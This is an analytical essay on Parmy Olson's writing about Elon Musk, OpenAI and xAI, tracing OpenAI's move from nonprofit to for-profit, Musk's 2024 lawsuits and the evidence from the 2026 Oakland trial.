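# Parmy Olson on Elon Musk, OpenAI and xAI

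## Who Parmy Olson is and how Musk came to sue OpenAI

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion who writes from Britain about AI, social media and regulation. She previously reported for the Wall Street Journal and Forbes. Her SXSW London festival biography lists two books, *We Are Anonymous*, about the hacker movement Anonymous, and *Supremacy*, which won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award for 2024. *Supremacy* follows Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has a smaller part in the book but appears repeatedly in her columns. He co-founded OpenAI, fell out with its leaders, set up a competitor, xAI, and then sued OpenAI. The day after he first sued, in 2024, Olson wrote that he was right about the company, whatever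 his motives. In January 2026 she called Grok, xAI's chatbot, the most disturbing of the mainstream AI tools.

Most of this work is opinion journalism, which limits what it can prove. Bloomberg states under Olson's columns, including *Admit it, you're in a relationship with AI*, that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the editorial board or the owners. A column is excellent evidence of what Olson thought on a particular day, but weaker evidence for the events she mentions, since she has a few hundred words and picks facts that support her argument. In the March 2024 column, for instance, she dates Google's purchase of DeepMind to 2015, when it happened in January 2014. The error doesn't weaken her argument, but the order of events matters to the history because the purchase was one of Musk's reasons for wanting OpenAI to exist, as Olson told Justin Hendrix in *The Race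 for AI Supremacy* (2024), a Tech Policy Press interview.

The book draws on more reporting. Olson interviewed people who had worked at both laboratories. *Battle to Win the AI Race*, an extract in the magazine Outlook Business, identifies several of them only as former employees, so readers have to trust her judgement of who they were and what they knew.

### OpenAI and xAI, 2015 to 2026

The quarrel goes back to DeepMind, which Hassabis and two partners founded in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel were early backers, according to Next Big Idea Club's *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of Olson's book. Olson also told Hendrix that before Google bought DeepMind, Musk tried to buy it with Tesla stock and the founders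 turned him down.

Musk did not want a single corporation to control such a technology, and he also had a personal disagreement with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page expected AI to elevate humanity, while Musk thought it was more likely to bring doom. Their most bitter argument came in the summer of 2015, according to Gary Rivlin (2025) in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”*, an extract from his book *AI Valley*. A few weeks later, Musk met Altman and others at the Rosewood Hotel, where they came up with the idea for OpenAI.

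They announced it that December as a nonprofit. Under American law, a nonprofit has no shareholders, must spend its money on its stated purpose and may not pay out profits to owners. OpenAI's purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave about $38 million in the early years, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). He had earlier put the total at $44 million, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk might be right about OpenAI*. He was a donor and held no shares, which later shaped the kind of legal claim he could bring.

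The founders soon discussed whether a charity was the right structure. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* includes notes of one such conversation, in which Musk asks about B-corps, companies that commit themselves to a social purpose alongside profit. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, suggests keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company, but prefers a new entity bound to the mission, and Musk agrees that this sounds better. The notes also include the view that the nonprofit should continue in some form. OpenAI is Musk's opponent and chose what to publish, so the notes don't establish what he finally consented to, but they make it hard to argue that he would never have considered a commercial entity.

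In Rivlin's account, Musk and OpenAI split over control. Google was still far ahead in AI; AlphaGo, a program from its DeepMind lab, had beaten a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Musk complained to Altman that OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind, and proposed either taking a majority stake and running it himself or folding it into Tesla. Altman refused, and in 2018 Musk left the board and stopped funding OpenAI. He publicly cited a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was developing its own AI for self-driving cars, but Rivlin writes that he privately gave OpenAI no chance of success. Reid Hoffman, an existing backer, put in another $10 million to help replace Musk's funding.

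That was far less than the work would cost. Top researchers commanded salaries of $1 million or more, and training large models could take weeks or months on rented computers. In 2019 Altman's answer was a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money while remaining answerable to the nonprofit's board. The funding agreement carried a warning across the top that the principles of OpenAI's charter came before any obligation to make a profit. Investors in the first commercial round could make no more than 100 times what they put in, a limit that Rivlin remarks only a venture capitalist could consider a cap. A stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion.

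OpenAI's nonprofit survived this step and kept formal control, but the research, staff and money now sat largely in a company beneath it, with investors who expected a return. Accounts often confuse this change with giving up nonprofit status. *Supremacy*, Publishers Weekly's review of Olson's book, describes Altman as abandoning that status.

Microsoft became the most important of those investors, investing $1 billion in 2019 and committing much more in January 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk called it "scary good" and warned that dangerously strong AI was not far off, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. He told Fox News in April that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit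 company" and that he planned a rival chatbot, TruthGPT. He launched xAI in July, and the company released Grok that November.

The nonprofit's control was tested the same month, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. After a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Olson emphasized this episode when Musk sued three months later.

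### The two lawsuits of 2024

Musk filed the first suit on 29 February 2024 in a California state court in San Francisco, against OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. He mainly claimed breach of contract, alleging that the founders had made a "founding agreement" to develop AGI openly, through a nonprofit and for the benefit of humanity, and that OpenAI had broken it by launching the for-profit arm and tying itself to Microsoft. He also wanted the court to find that GPT-4 already amounted to AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so such a finding would have meant that the licence did not cover GPT-4.

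The agreement was the weak point of Musk's case, because he could produce no signed contract under that name. His lawyers assembled one from emails among the founders and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's lawyers attacked this and dismissed the claims as fictitious and contrived, Christiaan Hetzner reported in *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (2024). Altman's side also suspected that the suit was a ruse to gain access to OpenAI's proprietary technology.

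On 11 June 2024 Musk withdrew the suit without giving the court a reason. The timing suggests he wanted to avoid losing. The next day a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss the case, and withdrawing voluntarily left Musk free to sue again, which a loss might have prevented.

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in the federal court for the Northern District of California. His new lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the earlier suit had lacked teeth. The second suit was broader and relied less on there being a contract. Musk now alleged that Altman and Brockman had deceived him into giving money, and he added a claim under the federal racketeering statute, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. In *Elon Musk makes a good point*, the journalist Mathew Ingram summarised the allegation that the founders had sold Musk on a nonprofit that would "decentralize its technology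 by making it open source" and had assured him that its structure guaranteed neutrality and a focus on safety. Ingram found little evidence for this in the legal documents. He also thought it possible that Musk had wanted control and that his worries about openness came later, which is OpenAI's position. Musk added Microsoft as a defendant in November 2024.

Breach of charitable trust came to dominate the federal case. Musk alleged that OpenAI had taken money for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. This claim suits a donor better than a contract claim because Musk had to prove only that he gave for a particular purpose and that the defendants diverted the gift, not that the founders had all agreed to one bargain.

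The case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026, with Musk seeking more than $130 billion, Eva Roytburg reported in *Musk vs. Altman* (2026). Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves by abandoning its altruistic principles, while OpenAI accused him of harassment, according to Bloomberg's *Musk and Altman Head to Trial in Feud Over Future of OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reported that the case ended in May on procedural grounds. On its page about the dispute, OpenAI attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy, regret at having left and a wish to derail a competitor. OpenAI is a party to the case, but Olson had voiced a milder version of the same suspicion two years earlier.

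Her column on the lawsuit appeared on 1 March 2024, within about a day of the first filing and before OpenAI had answered it in court. She was assessing the contract suit, which Musk later dropped. The jury in Oakland heard a different case, which covered many of the same events but relied on different law.

OpenAI and xAI both changed structure during the lawsuit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept control and a stake of about a quarter. xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and merged into Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, before he testified.

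### What Olson has written about Musk

Her pieces on him run from late 2022 to early 2026. The main ones, by date of publication, are these:

- **9 November 2022.** "Big Tech layoffs deflate Musk and Zuckerberg", on the cost of two billionaires' obsessions to Twitter and Facebook. The Japan Times carries it on its page of her columns. AI is not its subject.
- **1 April 2023.** A column on the pause letter, which appeared as The Star's *Elon Musk wants to pause AI?* (2023) and two days later in the Japan Times. Olson calls the letter odd, and her complaint is that it comes too late, with the risk already loose.
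- **1 March 2024.** The column on the first lawsuit, Olson's *Elon Musk Is Right About OpenAI’s Hypocrisy* (2024).
- **1 August 2024.** A column in the Taipei Times (2024) about a video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then running for president. The original poster had marked it as parody. Musk reposted it on X without saying so, and it drew more than 128 million views.
- **10 September 2024.** *Supremacy*. The date is that of the American edition, from Kirkus Reviews' *Supremacy*.
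- **14 November 2024.** A column on what Musk might do to AI policy under Donald Trump, which ran as Anchorage Daily News' *Musk’s AI nightmares could blunt Trump’s tech ambitions* (2024). Here Olson treats his fear of AI as sincere and still thinks him an unsafe pair of hands.
- **17 November 2024.** The interview with Hendrix, in which Musk is one of several powerful men around the two main characters. In another interview about the book, for the podcast Keen On America, the host suggested that Altman was closer to being like Musk than Hassabis was, and she broadly agreed.
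- **7 January 2026.** The column on Grok and fake nude images, Olson's *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (2026).

These are probably not all of them, since she writes regularly and newspapers that buy Bloomberg's columns give them new headlines. The three columns from March, August and November 2024 are free to read in full. Bloomberg's sites show non-subscribers only the opening of the one on Grok.

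Syndicated copies can differ from the originals in small ways. In Bloomberg's version of the March 2024 column, Musk "is calling BS" on OpenAI's stated mission. Gulf News' copy, *Why Musk is right about OpenAI’s hypocrisy*, omits the phrase and describes him as making his allegation in a lawsuit. Olson gives her own verdict, that he is right, in the next paragraph.

Several Bloomberg Opinion writers cover Musk, and their columns run in the same newspapers, so bylines also need checking. Dave Lee, its US technology columnist, wrote *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be Non-Woke Or Truthful, Not Both*, a piece about Grok that could easily be mistaken for one of Olson's. Another colleague, Thomas Black, wrote *Musk's AI Startup Is a Payload SpaceX Can't Afford*.

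## The case Olson made in 2024: a sound complaint from a suspect source

In her column of 1 March 2024, Olson separates Musk's reasons for suing OpenAI from the question of whether his allegations were true, and starts with his motive. In the full text, which Gulf News carries, she calls him thin-skinned and prone to grudges. As evidence, she says he invested in DeepMind, failed to buy it and then spent years disparaging Hassabis. He also backed OpenAI, tried to buy it, and started xAI after its leaders turned him down. She concludes that he is probably bitter and eager to hurt a rival, so readers should treat the lawsuit with some skepticism.

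Olson quotes Musk's allegation that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft and agrees with its substance, writing, "He's right." Altman had promised in 2015 to spread AI's benefits openly and make the world more abundant every year. Since then, she writes, OpenAI had grown more secretive and its structure more convoluted, and the abundance was going to Microsoft.

She then argues that this happens to AI laboratories in general. They begin with a promise to serve the public, but building more capable systems takes enormous computing power, and only the largest technology companies have steady access to it. The laboratories turn to those companies for help, and their original goals gradually give way to improving the companies' products. DeepMind set out to cure cancer and stop climate change, but its home page later advertised "transformative products" such as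 Google's Gemini. Olson thinks Mistral, a French start-up, is under the same pressure. In her view this matters because people are starting to use these systems for serious work, such as British lawmakers summarising public feedback, and an "opaque oligopoly" should not control such tools.

Her last piece of evidence is Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Musk pointed out in his suit that OpenAI had a nonprofit board with the power to fire Altman if he stopped trying to benefit humanity. The board did fire him, but he came back and removed some of its members. Olson calls this good for OpenAI's business but a betrayal of its supposedly benevolent goals. She hopes only that the suit, if it has any effect, will force AI companies to be honest about their intentions as they evolve. She neither predicts that Musk will win nor asks a court to undo the Microsoft deal.

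Olson repeated her wrong date for Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2015 instead of 2014, to Keen On America that November. Lessonist's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), an unofficial summary of her book, gives 2014, so the book may have it right. The correct date makes DeepMind's drift look slower. Google had owned the laboratory for ten years when Olson wrote, and by her own account the home page changed only during the recent race over generative AI, so the sale evidently did not end the mission at once.

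The claim that Musk tried to buy OpenAI is also imprecise, because OpenAI was a charity and had no shares to sell. According to OpenAI (2024), he wanted majority equity in a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI says in a later timeline that he created a public benefit corporation in September 2017.

### Musk in *Supremacy*

Olson gives Musk a better motive in the book and the interviews about it than she does in the column. She told Keen On America that, as an early investor in DeepMind, Musk knew what its researchers were doing and thought they were getting close to AGI. He wanted a rival organisation with no financial obligations that would work in the open, so that no single company controlled the result. She described his worry about AI as genuine and said he can put ideology ahead of his business interests.

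Musk gives a similar explanation. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Google had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and "basically infinite money and compute", and that its head, Larry Page, did not care about safety, Fortune (2023) reported. Olson says Musk's friendship with Page ended over an argument about the risks of AI, but Musk told Fridman that it ended over OpenAI, and that the key moment was when he recruited Ilya Sutskever. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the break was over principle and how much was over competition for staff.

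But the book is harsh on Musk. An excerpt on Pan Macmillan's page describes DeepMind's founders declining his offer without realising how much he "didn't like it when people said no". In her summary for Next Big Idea Club, Olson writes that he later told OpenAI's engineers that Hassabis was an evil genius who wanted to dominate the world. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind also dates Musk's dislike of Hassabis to his failed 2014 bid, which supports the column's claim that he holds a grudge. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, Hiltzik (2024) thought Musk's unpleasantness came across much more vividly in Olson's book than in Walter Isaacson's admiring biography.

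According to Lessonist's summary, Musk had mixed motives in breaking with OpenAI, since his other companies also depended on advanced AI. In Rivlin's extract in Big Think, a panicky Altman telephoned Reid Hoffman in 2018, when the laboratory was floundering, and the real problem was that "Elon's not happy". OpenAI's version is harsher on Musk, alleging that he withheld funding during the negotiations, before he left, and that Hoffman covered salaries. OpenAI wrote this while defending itself against a lawsuit, though Lessonist also reports that Musk proposed a merger with Tesla and withdrew his money when he left.

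The column probably differs from the book because Olson chose what to include, not because she changed her mind. She finished the text of the book in March 2024, according to NBR's *The two men who created artificial intelligence*. The column appeared the same month. A spiteful plaintiff with a true complaint makes a simpler column than one who is also sincerely frightened and partly responsible for the situation. But someone who read only the column could think Musk's fear of corporate control was a pretext, which Olson does not seem to believe.

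### How the need for computing power erodes a mission

The column gives DeepMind a few sentences, but *Supremacy* describes at length how the company's founders saw the problem coming and tried to guard against it. Olson told Keen On America that they decided to sell because bigger companies were offering their engineers two or three times what DeepMind could pay. Facebook offered $800 million, but Mark Zuckerberg refused the founders' condition that an ethics board, including independent members, have legal control of any AGI they built. Google accepted the condition and offered $650 million. Olson says the board was never set up, but according to Lessonist, Musk served on it briefly, so it may have existed for a short time before Google dropped it.

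The founders then spent years trying to regain some independence. They drew up plans for a separate organisation and approached people such as Al Gore and Barack Obama about joining its board. Olson reported that Google had signed a term sheet promising $15 billion over ten years. DeepMind flew its entire staff to Scotland to announce the plan, but Google called it off during the pandemic. "Instead of becoming a bit more independent, we became integral to Google itself," the co-founder Shane Legg told Olson, as quoted by NBR.

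This is much better evidence for her mechanism than a rewritten home page, because companies change their slogans for all sorts of reasons. Google twice agreed to specific safeguards and then withdrew them, and DeepMind could do little because Google owned the laboratory and paid for its computers.

A laboratory that wanted to stay independent had to find money for salaries as well as machines. In the Outlook Business extract, Olson says Hassabis had the upper hand in recruiting in 2017 because he could offer Google's cash and stock. He was known to email OpenAI's leaders to remind them of this advantage.

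The book also goes further than the column on the consequences. Olson writes in a piece for Next Big Idea Club that the share of academic papers with ties to companies such as Google and Microsoft more than tripled in a decade, reaching 66 percent in 2022, and that big companies have absorbed promising start-ups through deals built to avoid antitrust rules. She says the ethics boards that Altman and Hassabis set up were a whitewash. She names the lack of oversight as the biggest problem in AI, which more honesty from companies would not fix.

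She is kinder to the two founders, however, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of hypocrisy. She told Keen On America that neither had bad intentions and that the "force of gravity" around big technology companies pulled them in. Andrew Hill of the Financial Times describes her thesis similarly in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, saying that corporate interests corralled both men. But someone who means a promise, runs out of money and gives way isn't a hypocrite. The charge fits better if it is that OpenAI later kept advertising a mission it no longer put first. That is probably the fairest reading of the column, where Olson complains that OpenAI "still touts" the mission on its website.

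Her parallels are also uneven. Mistral was an ordinary company from the start, so it can illustrate dependence on other people's computers but not the betrayal of a charity. The LessWrong reviewer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, show that raising enough money as an independent company was hard but possible. That counts against the idea that DeepMind had to sell, but less against the claim about drift, because OpenAI stayed independent largely on Microsoft's money.

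### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published its first public answer to Musk on 5 March 2024, four days after the column, and largely accepted Olson's premise about cost. Its leaders had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, although Musk had urged its leaders to announce a $1 billion commitment. Musk agreed about the scale in a December 2018 email quoted by PBS: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

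The two sides therefore agreed that donations would not be enough, but they disagree about what that justifies. OpenAI argued that raising the money was how it pursued its mission. It pointed to a free product with hundreds of millions of users, and to projects such as Iceland's use of GPT-4 to help preserve its language. These benefits don't answer Olson's objection, which is about who controls the technology and who profits most from it. But she should have weighed them, because a charity that kept its principles but could not afford to build anything might have done humanity very little good.

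On openness, the reply weakened Musk's argument more than Olson's. Sutskever had told him that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant sharing the benefits, not necessarily the science. Musk answered "Yup", which left him poorly placed to sue over secrecy. The exchange also suggests that OpenAI's leaders privately expected to withhold research while the organisation's name and public statements promised openness, which is close to Olson's complaint. Musk responded on X that he would drop the suit if OpenAI renamed itself ClosedAI.

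In court, OpenAI's lawyers called the suit frivolous. They said the evidence would show that Musk had supported a for-profit structure under his own control and abandoned the project when he did not get it, Hetzner reported. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, attributed the suit to sour grapes: "If you can't innovate, litigate." Olson had already granted most of this. Musk's bitterness was part of her argument, and it is not evidence that OpenAI kept its promises.

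### What Altman's return shows

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company. Its board even decided what counted as AGI, and so where Microsoft's licence ended, as Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* explains. Musk's phrase "de facto subsidiary" therefore needs evidence that Microsoft had control in practice, and the best evidence comes from November 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman a job, and OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The directors had to take Altman back or risk losing nearly all their employees.

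Olson's account of why the board fired Altman is shakier. She writes that the board could dismiss him for no longer trying to benefit humanity, and adds: "They did." A week later OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI was reporting on a review of its own affairs. But the findings fit the old board's public explanation, which was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

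A narrower version of Olson's point holds. Whatever their reasons, the directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out. In an episode about OpenAI on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* (2025), the journalist Bethany McLean concluded that the board was "toothless". This was a serious weakness because the board was the organisation's safeguard. It is not quite the betrayal Olson describes, though, because if the directors were not defending the mission when they fired Altman, his return was not a defeat for the mission.

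### Whether Musk's motive matters

Musk's motives matter less because his complaint mostly doesn't depend on his word. In March 2024, anyone could check that OpenAI had a for-profit arm, that Microsoft had invested billions in it and that OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's design secret. Ingram made the same distinction between the man and the complaint in *When the worst person you know makes a good point*, when the trial opened in 2026. He added that twelve former OpenAI employees had filed a brief against the company's conversion. Several of them had already criticised OpenAI's practices in public.

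Musk's motive matters more for judging what the founders promised him in private, because he is a witness to those conversations and has reasons to remember them in his favour. It also matters for judging the remedy he sought. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time of the trial he wanted any award to go to the OpenAI nonprofit, which weakens the suspicion that he was after money. But he also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the conversion undone, and both would have helped him as a competitor.

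It also matters who was wronged. If Musk would have accepted a for-profit OpenAI with himself in charge, he can hardly claim that OpenAI betrayed him simply by seeking profit. The public and other donors might still have a grievance. Olson doesn't distinguish their grievances from his, and she may not need to in a column about hypocrisy, but a court does need to.

### Whether hypocrisy is a legal wrong

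When Olson writes "He's right", she seems to be agreeing with Musk's description of the company. She never quite says that OpenAI broke the law, but she has just summarised the suit as one about a broken founding agreement, so a quick reader could think she endorses that claim too.

A company can fall short of its stated ideals without owing anyone damages. To win, a plaintiff needs a duty that a court will enforce and the right to enforce it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. The legal claim closest to hypocrisy is fraud, which involves deceiving someone. Musk dropped his fraud claims and most of the others just before the trial, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly).

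Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, defended the first suit without claiming it would succeed. Like Olson, he thought people's dislike of Musk kept them from noticing that he was right. His example is a donor who gives a $50 million building for the free education of orphans, only for the charity to open an expensive child-care centre in it. Nobody would dispute that donor's complaint, but OpenAI's case is murkier because its founding document promised to open-source technology only "when applicable", and binding terms are much harder to write for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

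Zingales worries that if insiders can divert gifts, people will give less to good causes. He also worries that if OpenAI's route is lawful, other founders can raise their first money through tax-deductible donations and turn commercial later, at the taxpayer's expense. Musk made the same point about tax. Hetzner notes in partial answer that ordinary companies can set early losses against later tax bills, as Tesla has.

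Zingales also wrote that only the attorney general can bring such a case for a nonprofit. That was too absolute, since a federal court later let Musk's own charitable-trust claim go to trial. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, told the *Capitalisn't* hosts that an attorney general can replace a board that neglects its purpose. But when Zingales pressed her on what else a director would suffer, she agreed that the duty carried no real penalty beyond that.

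McLean offered the best defence of OpenAI in that conversation, arguing that rivals would build AGI whether or not OpenAI kept its original structure, so becoming a commercial company might at least preserve some influence over how it happened. Zingales replied that under OpenAI's charter, if another group could get there first, OpenAI should join forces with it and make sure the work was safe. He added that a nonprofit shouldn't care about losing the money.

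He blames Altman personally, while Olson mostly blames the economics in her book, and he wants a legal system that can stop the next founder from doing the same. Olson's request for honesty is weaker, because an AI company could satisfy it by announcing that it now worked for its investors, and the same few corporations would still control the technology. But honesty would have mattered to the people OpenAI recruited. Chan Loui recounts that when Brockman offered ten AI researchers far less than Google or Microsoft would have paid, nine accepted because they cared about how AI would be developed.

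## What the trial showed about her claims

The lawsuit forced both sides to hand over private emails and notes, and most of the people involved testified at the trial. Olson had almost none of this evidence when she wrote that OpenAI had abandoned its mission and that Musk was suing out of grievance and rivalry. She appears to have published nothing on the trial, the verdict or Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI. Her colleague Dave Lee wrote Bloomberg Opinion's column on the opening of the trial, *OpenAI Is Shedding Baggage. Now It Needs a Jury’s Help* (2026).

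### The founders' notes and Brockman's diary

The most awkward evidence for OpenAI was Greg Brockman's private journal. On 6 November 2017, while Musk was still on the board, Brockman wrote that he and Ilya Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a company that had a social purpose but could take investment. He did not want to say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight in which Musk could correctly say that they had not been honest with him. He added that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

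Musk's lawyers treated these lines as a confession that his co-founders had already chosen a for-profit company and were hiding the plan from him, their main donor. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash.

OpenAI published longer extracts in January 2026 and explains them differently. Musk had asked the two men, through his liaison Shivon Zilis, to "commit" to the nonprofit on his terms. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. In OpenAI's account, Brockman was working out why accepting would be deceitful, and the two men never accepted. OpenAI says the founders also considered removing Musk from the board but decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it morally wrong.

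The context helps OpenAI against the charge that it lied to Musk that autumn. It helps less with Brockman's remark about honesty, in which he predicted what Musk could truthfully say if they went ahead without him, as they did in 2019. OpenAI answers that Musk had left by then and had encouraged them to find their own way of raising billions.

OpenAI's rebuttal also does not address some lines about money. In an extract that 3DTested reproduces, Brockman calls the moment their only chance to "get out from Elon", asks whether Musk is the leader he would pick, and then asks, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" Ortutay (2026) reports in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* that Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. Self-interest is a harsher explanation than Olson's, which was the cost of computing. But the diary also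 supports hers. Brockman ranked a B-corp first and a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, which suggests that he could have accepted a nonprofit if someone had funded it.

Musk's side also quoted selectively. His court filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain essentially a philanthropic endeavour, but he wasn't defending a pure charity. In the notes of the September 2017 call about B-corps, he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" without losing the "moral high ground".

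Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case, was cautious about the documents. In March 2025 she declined to block OpenAI's conversion, calling the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She thought it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and Fortune reported that she expected the whole case to depend on that question. In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury, citing a 2017 entry from Brockman's diary among her reasons, according to The Republic. Her ruling meant only that a reasonable jury might side with Musk.

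All this concerns what the founders intended in 2017, but Olson complained mostly about what OpenAI did later. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar argument. He said OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019, moving staff and intellectual property into the company, and had given up open sourcing and safety after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. OpenAI also points out that the nonprofit holds equity worth about $130 billion.

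That is a lot of money for a charity, but it doesn't show that the charity decides what the company does. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an analysis on the University of Western Australia's website, concludes that the nonprofit controls the company in form, but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. Olson's argument depends on roughly this being true. The trial produced arguments for it but no document that settled the question.

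### What insiders said about Altman

Neither side had conclusive evidence, so both concentrated on character. Gonzalez Rogers said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors, were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. For Musk, this testimony supported his claim that he had been deceived as a donor. It also fits the WilmerHale review, which had blamed Altman's dismissal on a breakdown in trust, so it gives no new support to Olson's suggestion that the board fired him for deserting the mission. It is, however, a reason to be careful with Altman's assurances that he hadn't deserted it.

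Zilis, who had joined OpenAI's board after Musk left, raised a more specific worry. OpenAI had considered a deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company without an official product, in which Altman and Brockman were both investors. Zilis testified that the idea "felt super out of left field" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). If private holdings influenced OpenAI's spending plans, that would be better evidence that OpenAI had neglected its mission than a general reputation for dishonesty. But Zilis was not a neutral witness. Musk's lawyers also represented her, and she had sent Altman a warm message of support after the board fired him.

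Altman argued in his defence that refusing Musk had protected the mission. He told the court that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He said Musk had abandoned them, broken his promises and put the mission at risk. This is a good answer to the charge that the founders betrayed OpenAI's purpose in 2017, but a poor answer to Olson's point about November 2023, when the directors found that they could not get rid of Altman.

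### Musk's attempts to control OpenAI

The evidence on Musk's motives is stronger, because much of it predates any lawsuit. According to OpenAI, Musk said he demanded control in the 2017 negotiations because he had been burned before without it. By its account, he also wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and he surprised the others in a discussion of succession by speaking of his children controlling AGI. OpenAI is describing its opponent, but an email from Sutskever at the time fits its account. In it, Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as Lawler (2026) reported from the opening statement of OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt.

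After those talks failed, Musk pressed the founders to merge OpenAI into Tesla. He had already borrowed OpenAI researchers in early 2017 to work on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", according to Lopatto (2026). He left the next month. Brockman testified that Musk planned to build AGI inside Tesla, in secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to The Verge's *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026).

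A more favorable reading of these events is that Musk feared Google would control AGI, thought OpenAI was too weak to stop it, and looked for something stronger. Brockman partly supported this account, recalling that Musk cared most about having a counterweight to Google. Musk says he stopped funding OpenAI because its leaders were deceiving him. Even so, he planned a secret AGI project inside a listed carmaker, which makes it hard for him to object in principle to closed, commercial AI.

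On the stand, Musk said he was suing because OpenAI's change from charity to business was wrong and set a worrying precedent for other philanthropy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). He testified for three days. Ars Technica reported that Savitt's cross-examination was combative and that Musk lost his temper at times. Bloomberg Law's *Ringside at Musk’s Combative Week in Court* (2026) quotes him asking, "Can I answer this question without you interrupting me?" and Savitt replying, "I don't know." Losing his temper under hostile questioning is weak evidence of why he sued. The complications in his simple story of betrayal did him more damage, because they cast some doubt on his version, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026).

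A text exchange from October 2022, nine months before Musk launched xAI, counts against rivalry as the whole explanation. In it, Musk complained of "a bait and switch", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto, 2026). When Molo asked Altman whether Musk had been accusing him of stealing a charity, Altman looked confused and said no. Whatever Musk meant, he was unhappy about OpenAI's direction before he had a competing chatbot.

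### The $97.4 billion bid

In February 2025, Musk, xAI and a group of investment firms offered about $97.4 billion for the nonprofit behind OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the bidders wanted to return it to its original charitable mission (O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*). Altman refused and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of their bid.

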